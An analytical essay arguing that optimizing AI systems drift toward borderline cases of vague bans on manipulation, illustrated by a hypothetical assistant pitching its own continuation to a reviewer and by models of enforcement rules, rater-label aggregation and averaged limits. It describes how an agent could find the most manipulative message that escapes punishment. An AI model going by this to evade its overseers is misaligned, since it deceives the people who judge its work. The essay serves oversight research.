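# Why optimization pushes behavior into the borderline cases of vague prohibitions

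## The argument and its four premises

A prohibition is vague when it settles some cases and leaves others open, as the ban on manipulating people does. Almost everyone would agree that inventing a statistic to win someone over breaks the ban, and that laying out the evidence on both sides does not. Much everyday persuasion falls somewhere between, such as flattering emphasis, convenient silence, and appeals to fear or regret. This old difficulty has become a practical one because language models, the systems behind chatbots and artificial intelligence (AI) assistants, now write to very large numbers of people, and their developers want them to be helpful and convincing without manipulating anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as unsettled, so it also covers kinds of persuasion that some people would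 call harmless or good.

Influence is any change that an agent's message makes to what a person believes, wants or does. Manipulation is illegitimate influence, though its definition is disputed. An act is a clear case if competent judges who know the relevant facts would agree on whether a prohibition covers it, and a borderline case if they would hesitate or disagree. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes borderline cases as doubtful cases that give rise to competing verdicts. Together they make up the grey zone, which legal writers following H. L. A. Hart call the penumbra.

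Suppose an agent gains when its messages influence people and loses when an overseer, the person who decides whether its work continues, catches it manipulating. Suppose also that the overseer punishes only clearly manipulative messages. If messages become more effective as they get closer to clear manipulation, the agent gains most from the last message before punishment begins. That message is a borderline case, and the one furthest from honest advice. The agent will choose it even without a preference for manipulation, as long as it picks the highest-scoring message that escapes punishment.

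Four premises carry the conclusion:

1. Influence keeps rising as messages approach clear manipulation.
2. The overseer punishes only clear cases.
3. The agent searches well enough to find the most influential message that escapes punishment.
4. The agent gains from influence.

Each of the four premises could be false. If plain honesty persuaded people best, an agent seeking influence would be honest. An overseer who also punished doubtful messages would push the best permitted message back toward the honest end, but would punish some fair persuasion too. A clumsy agent might never find the best permitted message, and an agent with no stake in the reader's decision would have no reason to look for it.

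### Where the reward for influence comes from

Premises 3 and 4 correspond to familiar features of language model training. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received a high reward. Preference training uses people's choices between a model's answers, or their ratings of them. A reward model is a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer, so that its score can serve as the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally have the language model generate answers and optimize it against the reward model's ratings.

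In this arrangement, the system's answers can influence the people who supply its reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that an incentive exists for a behavior if the behavior raises the reward a system receives during training. It warns that a system could raise approval, clicks or watch time by manipulating the people who provide them. For example, a recommender system rewarded for engagement might do best by nudging users into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in. A system may still fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training has settled on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Premise 3 is that none of these obstacles stops the system from acting on the incentive.

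Premise 4 does not depend on training from approval. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *User manipulation* that if any of an AI's goals involves steps that run through its users, the AI by default has an instrumental reason to optimize the users too. For example, a system built to carry out instructions successfully has a reason to get users to give it easier ones, because it will then predict more success. The strength of this reason depends on how much the system can influence people. Carroll and colleagues note that trying to change people brings no advantage where doing so is impossible or very difficult.

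### Seven versions of one message

An imaginary water company has just finished a six-month trial of an AI assistant that predicts pump failures from sensor readings. The assistant writes to the reviewer who decides whether the project continues, and it gains if she says yes. During the trial it predicted 14 of 20 failures and raised 30 false alarms. Estimates of the yearly saving range from £40,000 to £400,000, most likely £120,000, but nobody has measured it yet. Of the five engineers who worked with the system, two want to keep it, two want to drop it and one has no opinion. All seven versions of the message recommend continuing, and each later one differs from the first only in the feature described.

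1. Full evidence: the message reports the successes, the false alarms, the range of estimates with the likeliest figure, and the split among the engineers.
2. Favorable ordering: the content is the same, but the 14 correct predictions open the message and the false alarms come in the last paragraph.
3. Omission: the message leaves out the false alarms.
4. Anchoring: the message opens with savings of "up to £400,000" and gives the likeliest figure further down, after the high number has had a chance to pull the reader's own estimate upward.
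5. Regret: the message dwells on how the reviewer would feel if she stopped the project and a pump then failed in midwinter.
6. Implied consensus: the message reads "Engineers who have worked with the system want it to continue." This is true of two of them, and most readers will take it to mean nearly all.
7. Invented figure: the message reports that the trial has already saved £300,000.

The full-evidence version is clearly permitted, and the invented figure is clearly forbidden. The other five are borderline to different degrees. Favorable ordering is close to the permitted end, since every message has to put something first. Implied consensus is close to the forbidden end, and changing the wording slightly to "all the engineers agree" would make it plainly false. Omission could be permitted or forbidden, depending on what is left out. If the false alarms had caused an accident, almost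 everyone would readily condemn the omission.

The sequence is only a rough ranking, and a reader might well find the omission worse than the appeal to regret. Premise 1 makes the empirical claim that influence grows from one version to the next. If that claim is true, and the overseer punishes only the invented figure, the assistant does best by implying a consensus.

### Three accounts of manipulation

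Philosophers have proposed several definitions and disagree about the middle of the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) sorts most of these definitions into three rough groups.

The first group of accounts defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising, so the most influential version, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend, counts influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. A second group treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it goes to something less relevant, and an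 emotion if it does not suit the situation. The third group defines manipulation as pressure that makes refusing worse for the target without amounting to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because the physician has made clear that he or she would be upset by a refusal. Most writers on pressure regard it as one form of manipulation among others, so a message that applies no pressure may still be manipulative.

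Applied to the seven versions, the three accounts give roughly these verdicts.

| Version | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | No | No | No |
| Favorable ordering | Yes, if the order works on her unnoticed | Only if it draws attention away from what matters more | No |
| Omission | Yes | Yes, if she ends up with a false picture | No |
| Anchoring | Yes | Yes, if her estimate ends up too high | No |
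| Regret | No, the appeal is open | Only if the feeling is out of proportion to the risk | Yes, on a broad reading |
| Implied consensus | Partly: the appeal is open, its weakness hidden | Yes | Yes, as peer pressure |
| Invented figure | Yes | Yes | No |

The appeal to regret shows the split most clearly. It is not covert, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses similar tactics, such as nagging and guilt trips, as counterexamples to the hidden-influence account. Ordering divides people for another reason. A surgeon who reports outcomes has to mention either survival or death first, and some defenders of "nudges" (small, non-coercive changes in how a choice is presented) infer that choosing the order on purpose is innocent. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a man in a packed subway car, where some bumping is unavoidable, who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of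 the door. The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse using it against someone. This reply is sound, but it leaves open which orderings resemble the deliberate bump.

AI researchers' definitions of manipulation differ in the same ways. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) define manipulative generative AI as relying on misrepresented information or taking advantage of cognitive biases and heuristics, so anchoring counts as well as the invented figure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead uses the test of whether the influence deliberately circumvents or degrades the target's capacity to reason. Anchoring may not meet that test, because a reviewer who has the likeliest figure in front of her can still reason perfectly well. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark with operational rules for 15 manipulation strategies, has a rule against borrowing outside endorsement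 to make a position harder to challenge, which covers the implied consensus. Its rule on false urgency would cover the appeal to regret only if the assistant also told the reviewer that she must act at once. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. On a strict reading, even the invented figure would be allowed if the reviewer knew that the assistant was arguing for its own project, because the objective would not be hidden from her.

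Some accounts suggest that even the full-evidence version may be manipulative. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* retells the philosopher Moti Gorin's case of a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks they will win the election. Michael Klenk similarly holds that a manipulator influences others while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. On such a view, an agent that selects messages purely by their effect manipulates with all seven versions, including the honest one. This is an attractive description of what is wrong with such an agent, but it would be hard to apply as a rule because an overseer who sees only the text cannot tell a sincere full account from a calculated one.

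Perhaps no definition of manipulation is adequate. Felicia Ackerman holds that none of its usual marks is either necessary or sufficient, and Shlomo Cohen (2025) describes a continuum from paradigm cases to innocent influence with no clear boundary. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the proposals in the alignment literature in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and found no principled line between counsel and manipulation that he could build into an AI. One proposal penalizes any difference between what a person ends up valuing and what she would have valued had the AI done nothing, but Byrnes objects that telling someone a plain fact can make such a difference. The lack of a clear line makes Premise 2 easier to believe, because overseers without an agreed test for the middle cases will tend to act only on the obvious ones.

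### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

The idea that a strong optimizer ends up at the margin of what its designers had in mind is older than today's language models. In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky argued that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring solution is at an extreme edge of the space of solutions and looks bizarre to the people who set the goal. If the goal is to have as many smiling faces as possible, the highest-scoring solution is a universe of microscopic smiley faces, because smaller faces leave room for more of them. Maximization systematically selects the extreme interpretation, whereas ambiguity alone would only produce an occasional random misreading.

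Forbidding the extreme solution leads to a companion problem, the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the option most like a forbidden one that the prohibition does not cover. In Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers give an AI the goal of producing human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, its options come to include giving people heroin, which scores higher. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 units of utility from any plan that does this, but the best plan then involves cocaine. When they penalize every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, the AI starts researching a new one. When they penalize forcible drugging by the AI, it plans to have an external machine do it, and then to pay humans to do it. Once they have ruled out all involuntary drugging, it plans an advertising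 campaign to persuade people to take heroin. They forbid that too, and the AI goes back to taking out the garbage until it becomes more intelligent and finds the option of altering human brains to make their own opiates.

When an AI's utility function U<sub>i</sub> has an attainable optimum X<sub>i</sub> that people find undesirable, they add a penalty P<sub>i</sub> to exclude it. The new function looks safe until the AI's range of options widens. The optimum then moves to some X<sub>i+1</sub> that is very similar to X<sub>i</sub> but differs just enough to avoid P<sub>i</sub>.

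Arbital gives three preconditions. First, the AI must be running a search in which the criterion that favored the blocked option also favors its neighbors. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all those neighbors, unlike tic-tac-toe. Third, the AI must lack a complete specification of what people value. The first precondition restates premises 3 and 4 for the case of persuasion. The other two explain how a ban can leave effective options available, which premises 1 and 2 assume.

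In the comments under the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this but doubted that it mattered. He thought no sensible person would build a system that maximizes something and relies on an improvised penalty to rule out bad solutions, because that approach looked doomed from the start. Yudkowsky thought their real disagreement was over whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space of options. Christiano's objection applies more to hand-written goals than to learned ones. A reward that rises when people are persuaded and falls when raters flag manipulation has the same structure as a goal plus a penalty, even if no programmer wrote the penalty.

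The ban on heroin in the happiness example is precise but incomplete, whereas the ban on manipulation is vague. Cocaine clearly falls outside the heroin ban, and the programmers clearly would have wanted it included, so they know at once that the rule has failed and what to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, where the question has an answer but the means of finding it are incomplete, from absolute ones, where no inquiry could settle the matter. Whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him is an absolute case. A reviewer who wonders whether the assistant left out false alarms faces a relative case, which the trial's logs will resolve. But a reviewer who knows every fact about the anchored message, including how the high figure affected its recipient, may still be unable to say whether the assistant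 manipulated her.

When a ban is vague, the next option the agent finds may be one that nobody can classify as allowed or forbidden. The overseer cannot report a loophole, since she does not know whether the message broke the rule. She can settle the question by stipulation, for example by requiring that the most likely estimate always come first. But this replaces the vague rule with a precise one, and precise rules are also incomplete. The assistant can open with the £120,000 and call it a conservative estimate.

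## What optimization theory predicts about where an agent stops

In the simplest case, the overseer enforces a sharp line perfectly, and the agent stops at that line only if its reward is still rising there. Suppose she could score each of the assistant's messages from 0 to 10 for pressure, meaning anything that pushes the reader beyond what the evidence supports, through emotion or deception. The full-evidence message scores 0, the invented figure scores 10, and she blocks every message above 6. If influence rises across the whole scale, the assistant's best message scores exactly 6. If influence peaks at 4, because readers distrust anything stronger, the assistant stops at 4 and would do the same without the ban.

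### The price of a limit

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrange multiplier, which replaces a limit with a price. Let R(x) be the reward for a message with pressure x, and let c be the limit. Instead of forbidding messages above c, imagine charging the agent λ for each unit of pressure above c and crediting it λ for each unit below. The agent then maximizes

R(x) − λ(x − c).

If the multiplier λ equals the slope of the reward at c, the agent gains nothing by moving a little in either direction. When influence equals pressure, that slope is 1, so the multiplier is 1. When influence peaks at 4 and the limit is 6, no penalty is needed, so the multiplier is 0. The general rule, which Boyd and Vandenberghe call complementary slackness in *Convex Optimization*, is that the multiplier can be positive only if the best solution reaches the limit.

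Economists call the multiplier a shadow price. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* illustrate it with a firm that makes goods from a fixed stock of raw materials. The shadow price of a material is the most the firm would pay for one more unit, which equals the extra profit from that unit. For the assistant, the limited resource is permitted pressure, and the multiplier is the boundary pressure at the line, which is the gain in reward from moving a little closer to what is forbidden. When the multiplier is large, the agent has much to gain if the overseer misplaces the line or mismeasures the distance from it.

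Some methods for training language models use such limits directly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one called Safe RLHF, in which developers train a reward model on judgments of which answers are helpful and a separate cost model on judgments of which are harmful. They then train the language model to maximize the average reward, minus a KL penalty for moving its output probabilities away from those of its starting version, while keeping the average cost below a limit.

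If the overseer limits average pressure rather than the pressure of each message, the agent can meet the limit and still send clearly manipulative messages to the readers who are easiest to move. Suppose each unit of pressure produces one unit of influence on half the readers and two units on the other half, and the overseer caps average pressure at 5. Applying a pressure of 5 to everyone gives an average influence of 7.5. Sending full evidence (pressure 0) to the first half and the invented figure (pressure 10) to the second half also keeps average pressure at 5, but raises average influence to 10.

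The limit also depends on who or what measures the behavior. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that answers questions about images and text under two budgets, one for harmful help and one for refusing legitimate requests, each set at 10%. After every training step, the multiplier on each budget rose if an automated scorer's average exceeded that budget and fell if it did not. Han shows that when a multiplier settles between zero and its cap, the true rate equals the budget minus the scorer's average error. If the scorer underestimated harm by an average of 3 percentage points, the true rate would settle at 13% under a 10% budget.

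One of Han's scorers overstated refusals by 16 points, so no achievable refusal rate could score within the limit. The multiplier on refusals kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of legitimate requests, and this unwarranted pressure against refusing weakened the limit on harm. On adversarial prompts not used in training, the model gave harmful answers 8.9% of the time without a budget, 7.6% with the uncorrected scorer and 4.8% after Han corrected the scorer's level. These results support the theory about multipliers more than the argument about boundary pressure, because the experiment's basic reward already favored harmless answers to harmful requests.

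### The same choice with a vague line

Now let competent judges disagree. Keep the scale from 0 to 10, let influence equal x, and let the share of judges who would condemn a message with pressure x be

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 6)/s)).

This S-shaped curve is close to 0 for gentle messages, passes through one half at x = 6 and approaches 1 for severe ones. The number s sets the width of the grey zone. With s = 0.5, the share who condemn the message climbs from 10% at a pressure of 4.9 to 90% at 7.1. The numbers are only illustrative.

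The curve describes what judges think and leaves open whom the overseer punishes. That depends on the enforcement rule, the procedure that turns their opinions into a penalty. Suppose first that she imposes a penalty of 20 whenever at least a share t of all judges would condemn the message. Setting q(x) = t and solving for x gives the point where punishment begins:

x = 6 + s ln(t/(1 − t)).

For a 90% rule, ln 9 is about 2.2, so with s = 0.5 the agent stops just short of 6 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 7.1. For a 50% rule, the logarithm is zero and the agent stops just short of 6.0. For a 10% rule, it stops just short of 6 − 1.1 = 4.9. The agent never gains by crossing the line, because influence cannot exceed 10 and the penalty is 20.

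Tightening the line without raising the penalty can make matters worse, because a smaller penalty that holds the agent at a lenient line may not hold it at a strict one. Under the 90% rule, going from 7.1 to 10 gains the agent only 2.9 units of influence, so a penalty of 5 is enough to deter it. Under the 10% rule, going to 10 gains 5.1 units, so the agent accepts the penalty of 5 and sends the most manipulative message available.

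Suppose instead that the overseer picks one judge at random for each message and follows his or her verdict. The agent then expects to receive

x − 20q(x).

One more unit of pressure adds one unit of influence and raises the chance of punishment by the slope of q, which is q(1 − q)/s. The agent stops where the two effects balance, so 20q(1 − q)/s = 1. With s = 0.5, this gives q(1 − q) = 0.025, which has two solutions. The higher one, at x = 7.8, is a low point in the agent's payoff, because a message there carries almost the whole risk of punishment without the full influence. The lower one is q = 0.026, which puts the agent at x = 4.2. The payoff there is 3.67, compared with 3.64 at a pressure of 4.0 and 3.62 at 4.4. At 10, the agent would expect to lose about 10.

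With a penalty of 5, the agent's best stopping point inside the permitted range is 5.0, where it expects a payoff of 4.4. Going to 10 makes punishment nearly certain but still leaves it with 10 − 5 = 5.0, so it ignores the ban. As the penalty rises, the agent stays at 10 until the penalty reaches about 5.7, then drops at once to 4.9. No penalty makes it settle at 7 or 8 under this rule. Rare checks have the same effect as small penalties. If the overseer reviews only one message in four, a penalty of 20 amounts to 5 on average, and the agent goes to 10.

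### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Doubling s to 1 widens the grey zone without moving its midpoint. The table shows the agent's choice for both widths and for two panels of judges that decide by majority, with the judges drawn at random for each message. The penalty is 20 throughout.

| Enforcement rule | Stopping point, s = 0.5 | Stopping point, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Punish if 90% of all judges condemn | 7.1 | 8.2 |
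| Punish if 50% of all judges condemn | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Punish if 10% of all judges condemn | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| One random judge | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Majority of 3 random judges | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Majority of 11 random judges | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The enforcement rule determines whether a wide grey zone attracts the agent or keeps it away. Under the 90% rule, the agent gets the benefit of the doubt, so more disagreement among the judges gives it more room, and it moves from 7.1 to 8.2. Under the 10% rule, a small minority can condemn a message, so the agent retreats from 4.9 to 3.8. Under the 50% rule, the width makes no difference. The premise that overseers punish only clear cases is thus a claim about the enforcement rule, and a vague prohibition does not by itself draw an agent into its borderline cases.

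If the water company's seven messages are evenly spaced along the scale, the 90% rule with s = 0.5 lets the assistant go as far as the appeal to regret. The 50% rule limits it to anchoring, and the 10% rule limits it to omitting the false alarms. Omission is also its best choice with a single random judge. None of these rules leads it to choose the full-evidence message.

The random judge deters the agent by making punishment uncertain, and the agent keeps its distance because each step up the scale raises the chance of punishment. The 10% rule works differently because, under any rule that polls all the judges, the agent knows exactly which messages escape punishment, however much the judges disagree. Larger random panels reduce the uncertainty, since the majority of a large panel nearly always matches the majority of all judges. A panel of 11 lets the agent go a full unit further than a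 single judge does. Better-informed and more consistent enforcement, which an overseer would normally want, therefore brings this agent closer to the line.

Uncertainty deters the agent only up to a point. As s grows from 1 to 3, the agent facing one random judge reduces its pressure further, to 1.5. At s = 4 the pressure rises again to 2.2, and at s = 5 it reaches 10. Verdicts are then so erratic that one more unit of pressure raises the chance of punishment by at most 5 percentage points, and the expected penalty by at most 1. Almost a quarter of judges would condemn even the full-evidence message, so the agent has little reason to be honest.

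For language models, the enforcement rule can depend on how developers combine raters' labels. Suppose raters label messages as manipulative or acceptable, and training subtracts 20 times the predicted chance of a "manipulative" label. If the developers keep individual labels, the penalty works much like the random judge. If they first replace each set of labels with the majority verdict, this creates a 50% rule, and a message that 40% of raters condemned carries no penalty. Requiring near-unanimity before a label counts, to remove noise, amounts to the 90% rule.

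### Uncertain legal standards

Legal economists studied the same problem in the 1980s. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, Calfee and Craswell asked how a firm behaves when it must act before it knows what a court will consider "reasonable." Later writers cite the journal version, Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

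The working paper assumes a firm that cares only about its average profit. The firm chooses a level x of some activity, such as the risk that a railroad's sparks will set fire to neighboring fields. The activity brings the firm a benefit B(x), which grows ever more slowly, and costs others L(x), which grows ever faster. The best level for society, x*, is the one where the next unit would add as much harm as benefit. The firm does not know where the court will set the standard, but it knows the probability F(x) that the court will find a level x excessive. If a firm that loses in court must pay for all the harm, its expected profit is

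B(x) − F(x)L(x).

To find out whether the firm goes beyond x* or stops short of it, Calfee and Craswell calculated what the firm would gain from a little more of the activity at x*:

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

The first part is positive and pushes the firm toward too much of the activity, because the firm may escape liability and leave others to bear the extra harm. The second part pushes the other way, because each increase in the activity also raises the chance that the firm will have to pay for all the harm. Either part can be larger. Calfee and Craswell argue that traditional models of deterrence overlooked the second part by treating the chance of punishment as unrelated to how badly someone behaved.

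The result depends on the penalty. If a losing firm pays only for the harm beyond what the standard permitted, a slight violation costs almost nothing. The second part then disappears, and the firm goes too far whenever it has some chance of escaping liability. If the firm instead pays a fixed fine K, its expected profit is B(x) − K F(x). This is the random-judge model above, with B(x) = x, K = 20 and F = q. The fine that leads the firm to the right level of activity equals the extra harm from the next unit of activity divided by the extra chance of punishment it brings. The traditional formula, total harm divided by the total chance of punishment, gives the same answer only when the firm has exactly two options.

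Even when a court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, its errors can push a firm away from the right level of x. Calfee and Craswell considered such a court in the case where harm rises in proportion to x and a losing firm pays for all of it. The firm restrains itself too much if the right level, x*, times the slope of F at x* is more than one half. For the judges' curve, with x* at 6, this is true for every s below 3. If the verdicts are spread more widely than that, the firm chooses too high a level of x.

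Calfee and Craswell also show that risk aversion makes firms that pay full damages more cautious. A model trained to maximize average reward would not have this extra caution unless the penalty itself produced it.

Later work also finds that the effect of uncertainty depends on how enforcement works. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that legal uncertainty makes risk-neutral parties worse off if larger violations make enforcement more likely or sanctions heavier, but better off if they act only with advance approval from a cautious regulator. The random-judge model is consistent with the first finding, since doubling s lowers the agent's best expected payoff from 3.7 to 2.1. The second finding is a warning about systems that submit each message to an overseer before sending it. If refusals carry no penalty, such a system risks nothing by submitting borderline messages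 and can keep trying them.

*Probabilistic Compliance*, which studies legal uncertainty without the usual theory of optimal deterrence, finds that less uncertainty tends to produce more compliant behavior. This matches the case of the 90% rule but contradicts that of the random judge. The paper also finds that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. Millions of scored messages can teach a model where punishment begins, so training may do for a model what lawyers do for a firm. A model that at first stayed well clear of the line because it was unsure where the line was could then move closer without any change in its goals.

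### Moving just far enough to pass

In the models so far, the agent chooses how far to go. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, studies people who start on the wrong side of a rule and change just enough to satisfy it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and may alter his application at a cost. The Jury wants to judge the original application correctly. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so if his application would be rejected and he can make it acceptable at a cost below 2, he switches to the acceptable version with the lowest cost.

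Their example is a school that uses the number of books in the parents' home to predict a child's success. Suppose children from homes with more than 100 books do well, and admission is worth the price of 40 books to any family. If the school sets its threshold at 100, families with 61 books buy 39 more and get in. If it sets the threshold at 140, only families who already own more than 100 find it worth buying the rest. The school then admits the right children, but many of their families have to buy books that nobody will read, and many applicants have exactly 140 books.

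Hardt and colleagues prove that raising a threshold in this way is nearly the best a Jury can do if costs are separable, which roughly means that each state can be given a number and the cost of moving is the difference between two numbers. The Jury can then learn a good threshold efficiently from labeled examples. For general costs, finding a rule close to the best possible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that is merely better than all similar ones is intractable in general, assuming that two classes of problems are different, as computer scientists believe.

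Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. They guessed how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features of a review. A spammer would lose little by adding words but a lot by removing a web link, because the link was the purpose of the message. They then simulated how spammers would respond to each filter. Their filter beat a standard one even when the spammers changed little and the guesses were partly wrong. The simulated spammers followed the theory's own account of gaming, so the experiment did not test how real spammers would respond.

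The assistant fits this account if its ideal message is the invented figure and each step back toward honesty reduces its influence. It will then take only as many steps as the overseer requires. Like the school, she can respond by setting the threshold below the level she objects to. The school must also discount the change in behavior, because buying books does nothing for a child's ability, but a message that the assistant has toned down from 10 to 6 really is less manipulative. Moving the assistant toward the line is part of what the ban should achieve, and the remaining problem is that it stops there.

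The theory also assumes that the rule is public. Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping a rule secret works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Reinforcement learning gives a model this kind of evidence, since each reward reveals something about the rule that produced it.

### Choosing among many drafts

A language model can end up near the line without precisely controlling how much pressure it applies. It can write many drafts, score them and send the best, which is called best-of-n sampling. Suppose the drafts' influence and manipulativeness each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two have correlation r. A draft with influence i then has an expected manipulativeness of r times i. If the system sends the most influential of n drafts without a filter, the expected manipulativeness of that message is r times the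 expected maximum of n draws from that curve.

| Drafts (n) | Expected highest influence | Expected manipulativeness, r = 0.2 | Expected manipulativeness, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

Nobody in this example wants manipulation, and the scoring doesn't measure it. Yet with r = 0.5 and 1,000 drafts, the chosen message is, on average, more manipulative than about 95% of the drafts. The effect grows slowly with the number of drafts, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 0.4 standard deviations. Methods that weaken the selection, such as KL penalties or quantilizers (which pick at random among the better drafts), reduce the effect.

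Suppose an overseer removes the clear cases, say every draft more than 2 standard deviations above the mean in manipulativeness. These are only about 2% of drafts, but without the filter they would make up about a third of the winning messages, each chosen from 1,000 drafts. With the filter, the winner's expected influence falls only slightly, from 3.24 to about 3.1, because other strong drafts replace those removed. About six in ten winners now lie just below the cutoff, between 1 and 2 standard deviations above the mean in manipulativeness, compared with one in seven of all the drafts that pass the filter.

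The boundary pressure depends on r, the correlation between influence and manipulativeness. If the two are unrelated, the selected draft is on average no more manipulative than the others, however many the system writes, and there is no boundary pressure. If the correlation is negative, because readers respond best to candor, selecting from more drafts makes the messages more honest. A positive correlation must also hold among the most influential drafts, since those are the ones the system sends. A tactic that works in moderation may backfire when it becomes obvious, and then a correlation measured on ordinary messages would overstate the danger. The effect also depends on how much the drafts vary. If a model's drafts all come close to presenting the full evidence, even one that is 2 standard deviations more manipulative than average may involve nothing worse than putting the evidence in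 a favorable order.

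## What philosophers say about borderline cases

Every enforcement rule in the models above requires somebody to classify each message as manipulative or acceptable. Philosophers disagree about whether such a classification states a fact when the ban is vague and, if it does, what fact it states.

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the best-known legal example, a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that people could not communicate by rules if general words had no standard instances, and concluded that each rule has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. Debatable cases share some features with the standard ones and lack others, and human invention keeps producing more of them. Neither logic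 nor the facts alone can settle whether a toy car is a vehicle, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding. Hart did not think that this makes most rules unclear. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, he accused the legal realists, who stressed the freedom of judges, of exaggerating how much the law leaves open.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that the ordinary meaning of a rule's words doesn't settle even its core cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) recounts his example of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, but the people who wrote the rule were hardly trying to keep out memorials. Similarly, if the water company's reviewer asks the assistant for a dishonest pitch so that she can train new staff to spot one, the message with the invented figure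 manipulates nobody. Whether a message is a clear case therefore depends on its circumstances as well as its words.

### A series of savings figures

Hart's debatable cases differ in kind. Philosophers of language more often study cases that differ only slightly, using the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that a million grains do not make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three requirements for such an argument. The cases must be in order along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighboring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must apply to the case at one end but not to the case at the other.

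The water company's assistant can produce a series like this. Suppose its message describes the trial fairly and gives one estimate: "The system should save about £120,000 a year." That is the most likely figure, and the message is acceptable. In each later version the figure is £1,000 higher, until it reaches £400,000. The last version presents the most optimistic estimate as the expected one, which is clearly manipulative. Yet it is hard to believe that any single step of £1,000 turns an acceptable message into a manipulative one. If no step does, the £400,000 message is acceptable, and the same reasoning in reverse makes the £120,000 message manipulative.

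An overseer who has to judge all the versions in order must change her verdict somewhere, and where she changes it may depend on the direction she is going. The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted that people who switch categories in such a series stay with the new category as long as they can, so that if they turn back, they apply it even to some items they had earlier put in the old one. She and two psychologists confirmed this in an experiment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An overseer who approved £190,000 and rejected £200,000 on the way up might therefore reject £190,000 on the way down, and an agent that submits one draft after another controls the order in which she sees them.

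### What three theories imply for the agent

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that one of the steps makes the difference and that nobody can find out which. On their view, vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Williamson explains this ignorance with a margin for error: someone can know that a message is manipulative only if very similar messages are manipulative too, because otherwise she would be right only by luck. If the last acceptable figure is £180,000 and the margin is £30,000, the overseer can know only that messages with figures up to £150,000 are acceptable and that those with figures of £211,000 or more are manipulative. An agent that seeks influence and avoids only clear manipulation will then write £210,000, which makes its message manipulative, although nobody can know that it is.

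This theory keeps ordinary logic intact, but even its supporters grant that it is counterintuitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it makes the location of the line depend on people's habits of speech in a way that nobody could work out.

Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, attributes vagueness to indecision rather than ignorance. People have never settled exactly what "manipulative" means, and they could make it precise in many acceptable ways. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable places for the last permitted figure run from £150,000 to £210,000. If the agent again writes £210,000, it is neither true nor false on this view that the message is manipulative. Supervaluationists still count it as true that *some* figure is the last permitted one, because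 every way of making the word precise has such a figure. But they deny that this is true of any particular figure, which critics find hard to accept.

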